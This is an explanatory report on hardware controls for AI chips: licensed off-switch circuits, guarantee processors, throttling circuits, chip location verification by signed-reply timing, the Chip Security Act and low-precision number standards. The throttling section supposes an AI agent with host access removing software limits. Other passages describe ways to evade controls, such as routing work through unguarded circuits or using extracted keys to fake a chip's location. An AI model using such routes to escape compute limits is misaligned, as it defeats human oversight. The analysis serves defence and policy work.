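### Thousands of small off-switches

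Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into every accelerator. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as sending packets of data left or right, and stops when its permission runs out. The design has to work this way because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and offline. Permission works as follows:

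1. When the chip is switched on, each block has an allowance of zero.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip's owner passes to an authoriser, such as a regulator.
3. If the authoriser approves, it uses its private key to sign a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block checks the signature with a public key wired into the circuit, then increases its allowance by a set amount.
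5. Each operation the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero the block stops, and the chip's results become useless.

The random number prevents an owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, received two licences per block per day, they would receive about 36 trillion licences in five years. The chance that a new random number would match any of the old ones is about one in 10²⁵.

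The blocks take up little space. Checking a signature needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the share needed for 10,000 blocks is

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ 80,000,000,000 = 0.5%

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block are too few once engineers add protection against tampering and against attackers who infer secrets from a chip's power use. But even blocks five times as large would need only 2.5 per cent of the chip's transistors. Stolen secrets are also less of a concern for Petrie's main design, which stores only a public key.

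The large number of blocks is the main defence, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the circuits they control. Petrie mainly wants to stop a secret project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. Stopping a government that has the chips in its own laboratories is a more ambitious goal.

The design also depends on keeping the authoriser's private key safe. A thief could use it to issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie suggests keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several parties to sign each licence. Licences would last for days, so a short network failure would not stop a data centre. But a chip that restarted during the failure would need a new licence at once, because restarting would reset its allowance to zero.

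### A processor between the chip and the outside world

Petrie and colleagues propose one well-protected checkpoint instead of thousands of small ones. Their open-source "guarantee processor" would sit in a sealed enclosure with the accelerator and monitor its traffic, and could also support safety evaluations. If sensors detected tampering, another circuit would wipe the secret keys and could permanently disable the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. The designers would keep that circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

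*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the proposal, argues that such a processor would be easier to audit than an accelerator. It could be smaller and simpler, and its makers could publish the design without revealing trade secrets. But it would have to keep up with all the accelerator's traffic, and Ansari notes that nobody has published a figure for how much this would slow the system.

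One option is to use the processor only to verify claims. Processors on thousands of chips could add up their counts of operations and sign a statement that a model's training stayed below a certain total, without revealing the exact number. Alternatively, the firmware could enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for any computation above a certain size. The chip's owner, a government or a group of governments could set those rules. To keep them current, the processor could also block the accelerator unless its owner installed a firmware update every three months, for example.

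The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set out the original, more sweeping idea, in which programs would have to pass through a compliance processor before the accelerator could load them. Ansari reports that Petrie and colleagues now think fully automatic checking on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. They also accept that a chip can't detect a user's purpose. A program that searches for security flaws performs the same calculations whether its user wants to fix or exploit them.

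An independent guarantee processor would also need the vendor's help to interpret the instructions it reads, because vendors document few of their chips' native instructions. It would need new software whenever those instructions changed.

### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest approach would use the performance counters that engineers use to tune software. Ansari, citing the research organisation RAND, reports that the H100 already counts floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. A vendor could add a limit on these counts, set by a licence. In one scheme that RAND describes, a GPU whose licence had expired would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Intel has already sold a similar system, On Demand, which unlocks processor features after purchase.

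Ansari considers these counters the easiest to manipulate, because vendors built them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. They also conflict with confidential computing, since Nvidia turns them off in confidential mode. To protect customers' data and also meter their use, a chip would need counters that only protected firmware could read. Ansari suggests using the existing counters for domestic rules, where cloud companies cooperate, and guarantee processors for international agreements.

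A chip can enforce a licence's limits only on what it can measure. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, requires budgets in units such as operations, tokens or running time, because a chip can't attest to a quantity as vague as "compute". People would still have to decide whether a use had caused harm.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

An off-switch is too drastic when nobody is sure there is a threat, and it also stops any other work on the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), Ma, Forzani and two colleagues at Princeton University therefore studied circuits that would slow down a language model while other programs kept running. They considered an AI agent that has broad access to its host computer and could remove any software limit, but they assumed that no software could reach the throttling circuits.

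They simulated an Nvidia A100 clock cycle by clock cycle and ran matrix multiplications of the sizes used in DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They then cut parts of the memory system to an eighth of their normal capacity or speed, or made them respond eight times more slowly. The L2 cache is memory that all the chip's cores use, while each core has its own "shared memory" for the threads running on it. The table shows how much these changes slowed the two stages of answering a question.

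| What the researchers restricted | Reading the prompt | Writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| L2 cache size | 80% | 3% |
| L2 cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% |
| Shared memory bandwidth | 63% | 17% |
| L2 cache delay | 3% | 80% |

Reading a prompt and writing an answer use memory differently. To read a prompt, the chip multiplies thousands of tokens by the same weights, so its cores use the data in the L2 cache many times. With a smaller cache, they have to fetch that data repeatedly from slower memory outside the cache. A longer delay in fetching data hardly matters at this stage, because the cores have plenty of other arithmetic to do while they wait. When the model writes an answer, each piece of data needs much less arithmetic, so a longer delay slows the cores down.

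The extra circuits are tiny. Restricting the size of the L2 cache takes one stored bit for each of its 16 sections, at each of 8 settings, in each of 40 memory banks:

16 × 8 × 40 = 5,120 bits

The delay and bandwidth controls for the cache need a little over 10,000 bits each, and the control for shared memory needs none. The shared memory limit took full effect within about 5,000 clock cycles. Shrinking the cache took about 80,000, because data already in the closed sections stays usable until new data replaces it. That is about 57 microseconds at the A100's clock speed of 1.41 gigahertz. (The paper says 50 milliseconds, which appears to be a slip.)

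Ma and Forzani also tried the controls on six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. Most slowed far less than the language model did, although one scientific program also depended heavily on shared memory. Switching off cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

Anyone using these controls would need to know what the chip was doing. In a test with Mixtral's dimensions, delaying the cache worked best on small batches and the other three controls worked best on large ones, with the change coming between 512 and 1,024 tokens processed together. A server answering 2,000 users at once might therefore need a different control from one answering 100.

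No one has built these circuits into a real chip, and the study doesn't cover how to detect a dangerous model and trigger the slowdown. Ma and Forzani argue that new kernels could recover little of the lost speed, because the ones they tested already adapt to the available resources, but they didn't test kernels written specifically for the throttled chip. With an 80 per cent loss of speed, the same work would take five times as long, but the answers would be just as good, and someone with five times as many chips could get them just as quickly.

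Ma and Forzani expect similar results on most GPUs, but accelerators with other designs could behave very differently. Groq's original chip, for example, has no caches to restrict. It also doesn't wait for late data, so a circuit that delayed some of that data would corrupt the model's answers instead of slowing the model down.

### What an operation count measures

Number formats make a limit on operations less effective, because an operation doesn't mean the same thing on every chip. OpenAI's Jalapeño performs almost four times as many operations per second at 4 bits as at 8. At full speed, a licence for 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations would last a day at 8 bits but about six hours at 4 bits. A limit on running time would instead favour the shorter format. Regulators would have to decide how much a 4-bit operation should count, and the answer would change as developers learned to train good models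 with shorter formats.

The same mathematics can also produce different counts. Some programs get extra precision by splitting each number into two fp16 numbers. Multiplying two of these pairs in full takes four multiplications, so a counter in the matrix unit would record four operations for what is mathematically one multiplication. If the counter also included multiplications by the zeros that pad a 300 by 300 weight matrix to suit a 256 by 256 grid, it would record 2.9 times as many operations as the model needs. Only someone who knew both the compiler and the chip could reconcile that count with the developer's own.

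Changes in how developers build models also weaken limits on training:

- **Mixture-of-experts models:** DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small share of its weights for each token, so training it took far fewer operations than its size suggests.
- **Fine-tuning:** This usually takes less than 1 per cent of the computation of the original training, yet it can add new abilities.
- **Distillation:** A developer could train a large model, never release it, and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below the limit.
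- **Longer reasoning:** A model can become more capable by doing more computation for each answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover.

A limit wired permanently into a chip would therefore become outdated. Petrie and colleagues want the rules to be in firmware, where their owners can revise them. But someone could also revise the rules for bad reasons, so flexible limits require more trust in whoever signs the updates.

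### Why limits have to be part of the design

Retrofitting a limit is hard because the limit has to cover every route through the chip. Petrie warns that an attacker could rewrite a program to use only circuits that no security block controls, and recommends checking the whole physical layout for such gaps. On the H100, for example, a limit on only the native 8-bit unit would leave open an older instruction that does the same multiplication in the 16-bit unit. Researchers found that route by experiment, but the chip's designers would have known about it from the start.

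New hardware also takes a long time to spread. Ansari cites an estimate that these mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. If work had started in April 2026, that point would come between late 2031 and 2034. Chips without the limits would remain in use in the meantime. An earlier proposal by Petrie would be faster because it uses the security hardware in existing chips and needs only new firmware, but a sophisticated physical attack on a single weak point might defeat it.

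Governments may have only a limited time to require such features. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and in 2023 only Samsung and Intel competed at that level. A rule that covered those three companies would have covered almost every leading accelerator. If more countries learn to make such chips, a government could buy or build chips without these features. Petrie and colleagues admit that any state able to make its own chips could gradually leave an agreement this way.

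Software designers can also adapt to a hardware limit, as DeepSeek did when it designed V3 around the H800's slower connections. One proposal would set a much stricter limit, restricting a chip's connections to less than 1 gigabyte per second outside an approved group of chips. But companies have trained models of up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, and one such project synchronised its machines only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether these methods can produce models that match the leading ones. Ansari found no analysis of which bandwidth limit would stop the largest training runs without disrupting other large computations.

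### The case for built-in limits

Supporters of such chips mainly want to help governments that don't trust each other. Petrie and colleagues argue that a state won't restrict its own AI industry unless it is sure its rivals are doing the same. Inspectors could check, but they might learn military or commercial secrets, and the major powers may not agree on who should send them. A chip with a published design could do some of the checking and report only whether its owner had followed the rules.

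They also built a simple model of when such an agreement would hold. It would probably be stable if early detection kept a cheater's chance of winning the race at 75 per cent or less, and if the participants saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without coordination. The participants must also value victory at no more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing, cheating at these limits is worth

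0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01

compared with 1 for keeping the agreement, so the two options are about equal. The result depends heavily on how dangerous governments believe AI to be.

Other supporters want controls that still work after a chip has been sold. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that analysts claim smugglers may have moved as many as 1.5 million Nvidia AI chips despite export controls. A smuggled chip with an off-switch would stop working when its licence ran out. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments might license chips if the risks of AI justified it, or for less trusted buyers. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they can no longer track its hardware.

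Chip makers have little commercial reason to add such limits. CNAS (2024), a US think tank, therefore recommended public funding for research and a promise to manufacturers that chips with an agreed set of security features would be exempt from new export restrictions.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia rejects the idea. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, published by its chief security officer in August 2025, calls built-in controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars, so the company argues that a hacker who gained control of a universal off-switch could do enormous damage. It also argues that customers abroad would stop trusting American technology.

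Nvidia was then under pressure from two governments. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that some US lawmakers wanted stronger controls, including the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking chips, while Chinese officials alleged that Nvidia's chips already contained back doors. According to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor, says Nvidia*, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain whether its H20 chip had one, which Nvidia denied. The episode supports the company's point about trust, because suspicion alone caused trouble with a major customer.

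Nvidia cites the Clipper Chip, a US government project from 1993, as a precedent. The chip encrypted users' messages, but the government could obtain the keys to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and it made people less willing to trust such systems. The comparison is only partly fair, because the Clipper Chip gave the government access to private messages, whereas an off-switch need not reveal any data. Petrie and colleagues also want a design that anyone can inspect, so Nvidia's objection to secret back doors doesn't apply to it. However, both systems depend on a small number of very valuable keys, and a design flaw could affect every chip at once.

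Nvidia accepts controls that the customer operates. Mascellino (2026), in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, reports that in September 2026 the company introduced a system that combines software controls with hardware monitoring. One part, Sentry, can isolate an AI agent within milliseconds if the agent crosses a security boundary. Lacsina (2026), in *Nvidia builds hardware 'kill switch' to stop AI agents that go rogue*, uses the term "kill switch", which Nvidia had rejected. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, however, the operator defines what agents may do, and the system acts on the agents without disabling the GPU.

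This system enforces some of its rules in BlueField-4, an Nvidia chip that handles a server's network traffic. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a custom network chip could serve as an early guarantee processor, because it is already placed to monitor what enters and leaves the server. The two ideas therefore involve some of the same engineering, and the main disagreement is whether the owner or an outside authority should set the rules.

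Lawmakers can also require an off-switch without changing the chip. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) describes a US proposal from July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that cost at least $100 million to train. Fines could reach $20 million a day. A company could comply by turning off its own servers, so the bill would work only against companies within reach of US law.

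### Security, sovereignty and power

Some past software limits on chips have failed, so critics have good reason to doubt that new ones would last. Ansari also points to the serious weaknesses that researchers repeatedly found in SGX, Intel's system for isolating sensitive programs. An AI chip would be harder to secure against an owner who wanted to unlock it, because the owner could keep it in a laboratory for years.

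How secure a limit must be depends on who wants to break it. Ansari argues that signed firmware and similar existing methods could, in principle, deter most companies from evading licence fees or reporting rules. Well-funded groups might attack the hardware physically, so the protection has to make an attack more expensive than complying. Governments could probably unlock individual chips, but unlocking thousands would be impractical. Ansari is more worried that a government might insert a hidden weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip of that type. For treaties, Ansari recommends hardware that reveals tampering instead of trying to make tampering impossible, much as nuclear inspectors use seals and records to detect cheating.

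The objections about sovereignty would remain even with better engineering. If one country could withhold licences, it could shut down hospitals, companies and research in every country that bought its chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with their governments' consent and can't switch them off remotely. Requiring several governments to approve each shutdown would reduce any one country's power, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. The threat of a shutdown could also encourage importing countries to develop their own chips. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up a rival's domestic industry.

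Limits on chips could also concentrate power within a country. Large AI companies might shape the licensing rules to exclude smaller competitors and university researchers, and an authoritarian government could deny computing power to its critics. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a worldwide system would have "significant potential for abuse" and say it makes sense only if AI could be as dangerous as nuclear technology.

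They suggest that governments could reduce the risk by using the chips only to verify claims. Such a chip would report what it had done but would not enforce any rules, so nobody could use it to shut down a data centre. A country that broke an agreement could keep computing, and the others would have to respond with sanctions or diplomacy, as they do when a country breaks an arms treaty.

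## Can the location of an AI chip be verified?

A server can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. This needs much less new hardware than limiting what a chip does, and some chips already in use may be able to support it. Location verification is also closer to becoming law than the other proposals for overseeing AI through hardware. The test can show that a chip is near its expected location, but not who is using it or where a chip that fails the test has gone.

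The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Tom's Hardware reported 1.5 million, more than three times as many, and researchers can't determine the true number because they know only about detected smuggling. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity to divert it.

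### Timing a signed reply

Ping-based location verification uses trusted computers in known places, called landmark servers:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and returns the result.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature.

The random number and the signature do the same job as in the signed reports that GPUs already produce. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to travel both ways, so

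maximum distance = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200 km

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server.

Suppose the server is in Singapore. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fibre. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen. Radio signals are faster, at about 300 kilometres per millisecond, but a reply from Shenzhen over a private radio link would still take more than 17 milliseconds.

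The time the chip spends signing also increases the calculated maximum distance. If signing takes 4 of the 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 600 kilometres. The server can safely subtract only the shortest time in which the chip could sign. If it subtracted more, a chip that signed faster than expected could be farther away than the calculated maximum.

Using several servers can narrow the area. If two servers are 1,500 kilometres apart and each gets a reply over fibre in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of both, in an area 500 kilometres wide and about 1,300 long. Servers close to the chip help more. If a server is 300 kilometres from a border, a fibre reply in less than 3 milliseconds shows that the chip is not on the other side. A genuine reply from a chip 1,000 kilometres away takes at least 10 milliseconds.

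Satellite positioning is far more precise than timing signals between a chip and servers, but IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal from 2024, proposes timing because GPS is easier to falsify. An owner can feed a receiver false satellite signals but can't make a real signal travel faster than light. A technical outline with the same title drew on interviews with seven professors and reports median errors below 100 kilometres in research, depending on how close together the servers are.

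### What a reply leaves open

An owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a chip can appear farther away than it is but not nearer. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is close to the server. A slow reply might mean that someone has moved the chip, but congestion or an indirect cable route could also explain it. A chip that doesn't reply might be in China, in storage or broken. Regulators would need a record of where each chip is supposed to be to notice these cases, and would then have to investigate them.

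The test locates a chip's private key, not the chip itself. If a smuggler extracted the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore could sign the replies while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Nvidia gives each GPU its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by its hardware characteristics instead of a stored key. Their prototype correctly identified up to 100 per cent of GPUs in small tests. Those tests can't show whether a fingerprint remains recognisable among hundreds of thousands of similar chips, or after years of ageing have changed a chip's circuits.

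A verifier can also learn little about how a chip is used from its location. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running regional services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The timing used to check its location would be the same in both cases. Export rules therefore have to cover rented chips separately. In November 2026, NVIDIA said it was applying new US rules on remote access to its chips worldwide.

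### How timing compares with other methods

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, assessed the options in September 2026. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, covers five kinds of method:

- inspectors visiting the site
- inspections by mail
- inspections by video
- software that keeps an inventory
- geolocation, which includes GPS, timing, and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to

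The researchers judged each method by whether its results were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and site visits met all four criteria. The others were too easy to defeat, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would find per dollar. Timing did at least as well as site visits in every scenario. It also becomes cheaper relative to site visits as the number of chips grows, since a server can test many chips without anyone traveling. CSET describes the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". The IAPS proposal two years earlier had estimated it at under $1 million.

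CSET recommends a centralised timing system, with site visits to follow up suspicious results. One organisation would be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several sales. That organisation could be the chip's designer, a trusted third party or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls. A third party certified by BIS would run the servers, because a company that checked its own customers would have a conflict of interest. Companies could choose their own method at first, and after a trial period BIS could require whichever worked best.

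CSET supports location checks with reservations. It expects them to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says their "significant shortcomings" have received too little attention. Smugglers would adapt, and Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how many the extra cost would deter. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives CSET's figure for the best achievable accuracy as about 20 miles (32 kilometres), which is enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen but not two data centres in the same city. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay can spoil the estimate.

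### What Nvidia's software checks

Nvidia already has software, now called Fleet Intelligence, that does part of this. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional service for data centres that wanted to monitor the health of their GPUs, and said then that its GPUs had no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends readings such as temperature, power use and errors to Nvidia's cloud service. The program's code is public, and the program can't change the GPU's settings.

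According to Nvidia, the service also uses confidential-computing technology to attest GPUs daily or on request. Nvidia's technical description doesn't explain how the service determines their location. PC Guide, relaying a Reuters report, says the software estimates location from the delay between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, and is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address. The missing explanation matters because a computer near the server could answer the timed message on behalf of a distant GPU if the service times one message and checks the signature on another. The delay limits how far away the GPU can be only if the GPU signs a fresh number within the timed exchange.

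Fleet Intelligence can monitor older Hopper GPUs such as the H100, but offers signed identity checks only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The H100 can produce signed reports, so it probably already has the circuitry for these checks. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for location checks, says working prototypes already run on H100s. In May 2025, Reuters reported that independent experts agreed with Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who has designed chips, that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Older chips are worth covering because vendors have openly sold H100s at a market in Shenzhen, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

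On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use the tool to confirm the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Nvidia gave no starting date, and it will continue to check some sites in person. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) notes that the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer senators' questions about export controls three days after the announcement.

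Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 GPUs at that point, less than a quarter of the smuggling estimate of 450,000. A smuggler also has no reason to install it. The requirement will work best against a legitimate buyer that diverts some of its chips, as long as someone compares the GPUs that report with those Nvidia sold.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would make some form of verification a condition of export. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*, the bill would mainly require location checks for advanced AI chips, reports from chip makers when they learn of possible diversion, and a Commerce Department study of further methods.

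People often describe the bill as a tracking mandate, but the text is looser than that. House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows any of the following:

- regular audits or inventories at the place where the chips should be
- regular certification by a US-headquartered company that it still securely controls them
- timing through a trusted landmark server
- another mechanism that the Secretary of Commerce accepts

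The wording has also changed. The text published by the House Rules Committee (2025) in August 2025 would have required a mechanism that "permits location verification". The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would instead require reliable verification of whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", and only "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes this version and points out that its first option, "periodic" audits, need not be random, so a company that knew the date could return its chips before the inspectors arrived.

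Under the March text, the Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose the requirement, using techniques already feasible when it passed. That favours software and firmware for existing designs over new circuits. The requirement would apply when a company exported a chip, re-exported it or transferred it within a foreign country. It would apparently not apply to a chip already installed abroad until the chip was re-exported or transferred.

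Supporters have tried to pass the bill as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. In June, Huizenga (2026), the bill's sponsor in the House, drafted an amendment to do this. It begins by ordering a study of possible mechanisms and of incentives for the industry to adopt them. In July, the Office of Senator Banks' *Tech* (2026) reported that the leaders' package of changes to the Senate's defence bill would include the Chip Security Act and two other bills on chips. Negotiations continued in mid-November, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

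### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia took a different view in private. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarises Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review for an article of 12 November. Foster recalled that when technical safeguards came up, the reaction of Nvidia's representatives was "yeah, of course we can do this", but that they "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

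This is one supporter's memory of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. CAIS Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop", and by the end of November the company was preparing to require its own version. The basic method is therefore probably feasible. The industry's objection about reliability is stronger. Trade associations want tests "at a global deployment scale" before any mandate, and nobody has yet shown how often compliant chips would fail the check or how well the system would resist a well-funded smuggler. CAIS Action Fund replies that this standard is impossible to meet, because the same associations oppose the deployment that would provide the evidence. CSET's trial period, with each company free to choose its method, would be one way to resolve this.

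Another objection, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, is that compulsory location features could add weaknesses that attackers might exploit. The risk depends on the design. An attacker could do less with a program that can only read and report data, like Nvidia's, than with firmware that can disable a chip, although stolen reports would still reveal where a company keeps its GPUs. CAIS Action Fund says that the bill's text rules out requiring kill switches or geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. That may not reassure foreign customers. When China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025, it alleged both location tracking and remote shutdown, according to Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

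Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. A failed check could then stop the chip from working instead of only alerting an inspector, so a congested network or a faulty landmark server could disable an honest customer's chip.

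## Which standards specify the interface between AI software and chips?

Published standards cover parts of this interface, but none in wide use specifies how a matrix unit adds up a long sum. The vendor usually chooses the order of the additions and the precision of the running total. The standards do define how to store low-precision numbers, how to describe a model and, for some chips, which instructions software may use. There are also detailed shared protocols for attestation, but they cover a chip's identity and firmware, not its arithmetic.

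| Level | Standard | Does it fix the result of a long sum? |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | OCP microscaling formats | No |
| Numbers | IEEE P3109 (draft) | Only if a vendor claims to match an optional definition |
| Models | ONNX | No |
| Models | StableHLO | No, but a program can request a precision for the running total |
| Instructions | Nvidia's PTX | No, for matrix units |
| Instructions | RISC-V vector instructions | Yes, if the program uses the ordered version |

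### Blocks of numbers that share a scale

The Open Compute Project (OCP) is an industry group, founded by Facebook in 2011, that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware. In 2023 it published the microscaling (MX) formats, written by seven companies including AMD, Intel, Microsoft and Nvidia. An MX block holds 32 numbers of 8, 6 or 4 bits each and one shared 8-bit scale, which is always a power of two. Including the scale, the 4-bit version uses 4.25 bits per number.

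To fill a 4-bit block, software needs a scale that brings the numbers into the range of fp4, whose largest value is 6. The specification suggests finding the largest power of two that doesn't exceed the block's largest number, and dividing it by 4, the largest power of two in fp4. If the largest number is 22, that power is 16 and the scale is 4. Four of the 32 numbers might then change as follows:

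| Original | Divided by the scale | Stored in fp4 | Value when read back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 5.5 | 6 | 24 |
| −6.4 | −1.6 | −1.5 | −6 |
| 3.3 | 0.825 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The smallest number disappears because it shares a scale with a much larger one. The suggested rule can also cut off the largest number. If the 22 were a 30, the scale would still be 4, and 30 ÷ 4 = 7.5 is too big for fp4, so the software would store 6, which reads back as 24. A scale of 8 would turn 30 into 32, which is closer, but it would also turn −6.4 into −8. In 2025 Nvidia researchers reported that training could fail with the suggested rule but succeeded when they rounded the scale up.

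The MX specification defines what the bits mean much more fully than how to calculate with them. To multiply two blocks, a chip adds up 32 products and multiplies the total by both scales. The specification leaves the order and internal precision of that sum to the chip's designer, so two compliant chips can return different answers for the same blocks.

Nvidia's Blackwell and AMD's MI350 chips both support MX formats. Blackwell also supports NVFP4, a 4-bit alternative developed by Nvidia, which helped write the shared MX standard. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 values and a scale that need not be a power of two.

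### IEEE's draft standard for arithmetic

IEEE, the standards body that maintains IEEE 754, is working on P3109, a standard for machine-learning arithmetic. Its editors, Fitzgibbon, Wintersteiger and Sarnoff (2026), explain in *Novel Aspects of IEEE SA P3109 Arithmetic Formats for Machine Learning* that vendors had built at least three incompatible 8-bit formats, which differed, for example, in whether they included infinities. IEEE's *P3109* adds that the makers of machine-learning systems work from inconsistent assumptions, even though these systems are often part of safety-critical ones.

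P3109 is still a draft. IEEE's standards association, IEEE SA, approved the project in February 2023 and lists no published standard from it. IEEE's *Interim Report on Binary Floating-point Formats for Machine Learning* (2026), dated 26 June, leaves the voters' names and approval date blank and prohibits using the draft for compliance. Fitzgibbon and colleagues still called P3109 a draft in October, after a further revision in September.

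Four parameters define each P3109 format:

- the total number of bits
- the number of significant bits
- whether the format includes negative numbers
- whether it includes infinities

"Binary8p4se", for example, has 8 bits in total and 4 significant bits. It is signed, and it is extended, meaning it has infinities. Its largest finite number is 224.

Infinities use up scarce bit patterns, but leaving them out can cause errors. Software often hides a token from the attention calculation by setting its score to minus infinity, which reduces its weight to exactly zero. In an 8-bit format without infinities, it would have to use the lowest available number instead, such as −240. Suppose the only visible token has a score of −224. The software normally subtracts the largest score first, which leaves 0 for the visible token and −16 for the hidden one. The hidden token's weight is then e⁻¹⁶, or about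 one nine-millionth of the visible token's. But if the software then multiplies the scores by 0.1, the relative weight rises to e⁻¹·⁶, or about 0.2, and the hidden token gets about 17 per cent of the attention. IEEE's draft uses an example of this kind to explain why it offers versions with and without infinities.

### The same bits with different values

P3109 and the OCP formats assign different values to the same bit patterns. All compliant chips would have to support one particular 4-bit P3109 format, and its positive values are exactly half those of OCP's fp4:

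| Bits | OCP fp4 | P3109's required 4-bit format |
|---|---|---|
| 0001 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0100 | 2 | 1 |
| 0111 | 6 | 3 |
| 1000 | −0 | NaN |

If a chip read OCP data as P3109 data, values would be halved, and a harmless negative zero would become NaN, which could spread through the calculation. Software can convert the data and double each block's scale to make up for the halving. A model without such scales could lose accuracy, for instance because OCP's 8-bit E4M3 format goes up to 448, which is too large for P3109's Binary8p4se format.

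The working group has changed its mind about this difference. *P3109 Update re Exponent Bias* reports that the group voted in April 2025 to adopt a different formula for exponents, partly to match the widely used OCP formats, but the June 2026 draft uses the earlier formula again. One advantage of the earlier formula, according to Fitzgibbon and colleagues, is that the number 1 always has the middle bit pattern of the positive range.

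### Exact arithmetic, then rounding

P3109 defines each operation in four steps:

1. Convert the inputs to exact real numbers.
2. Perform the operation exactly.
3. Round the result to the number of significant bits in the output format.
4. If the result is out of range, apply the chosen saturation rule.

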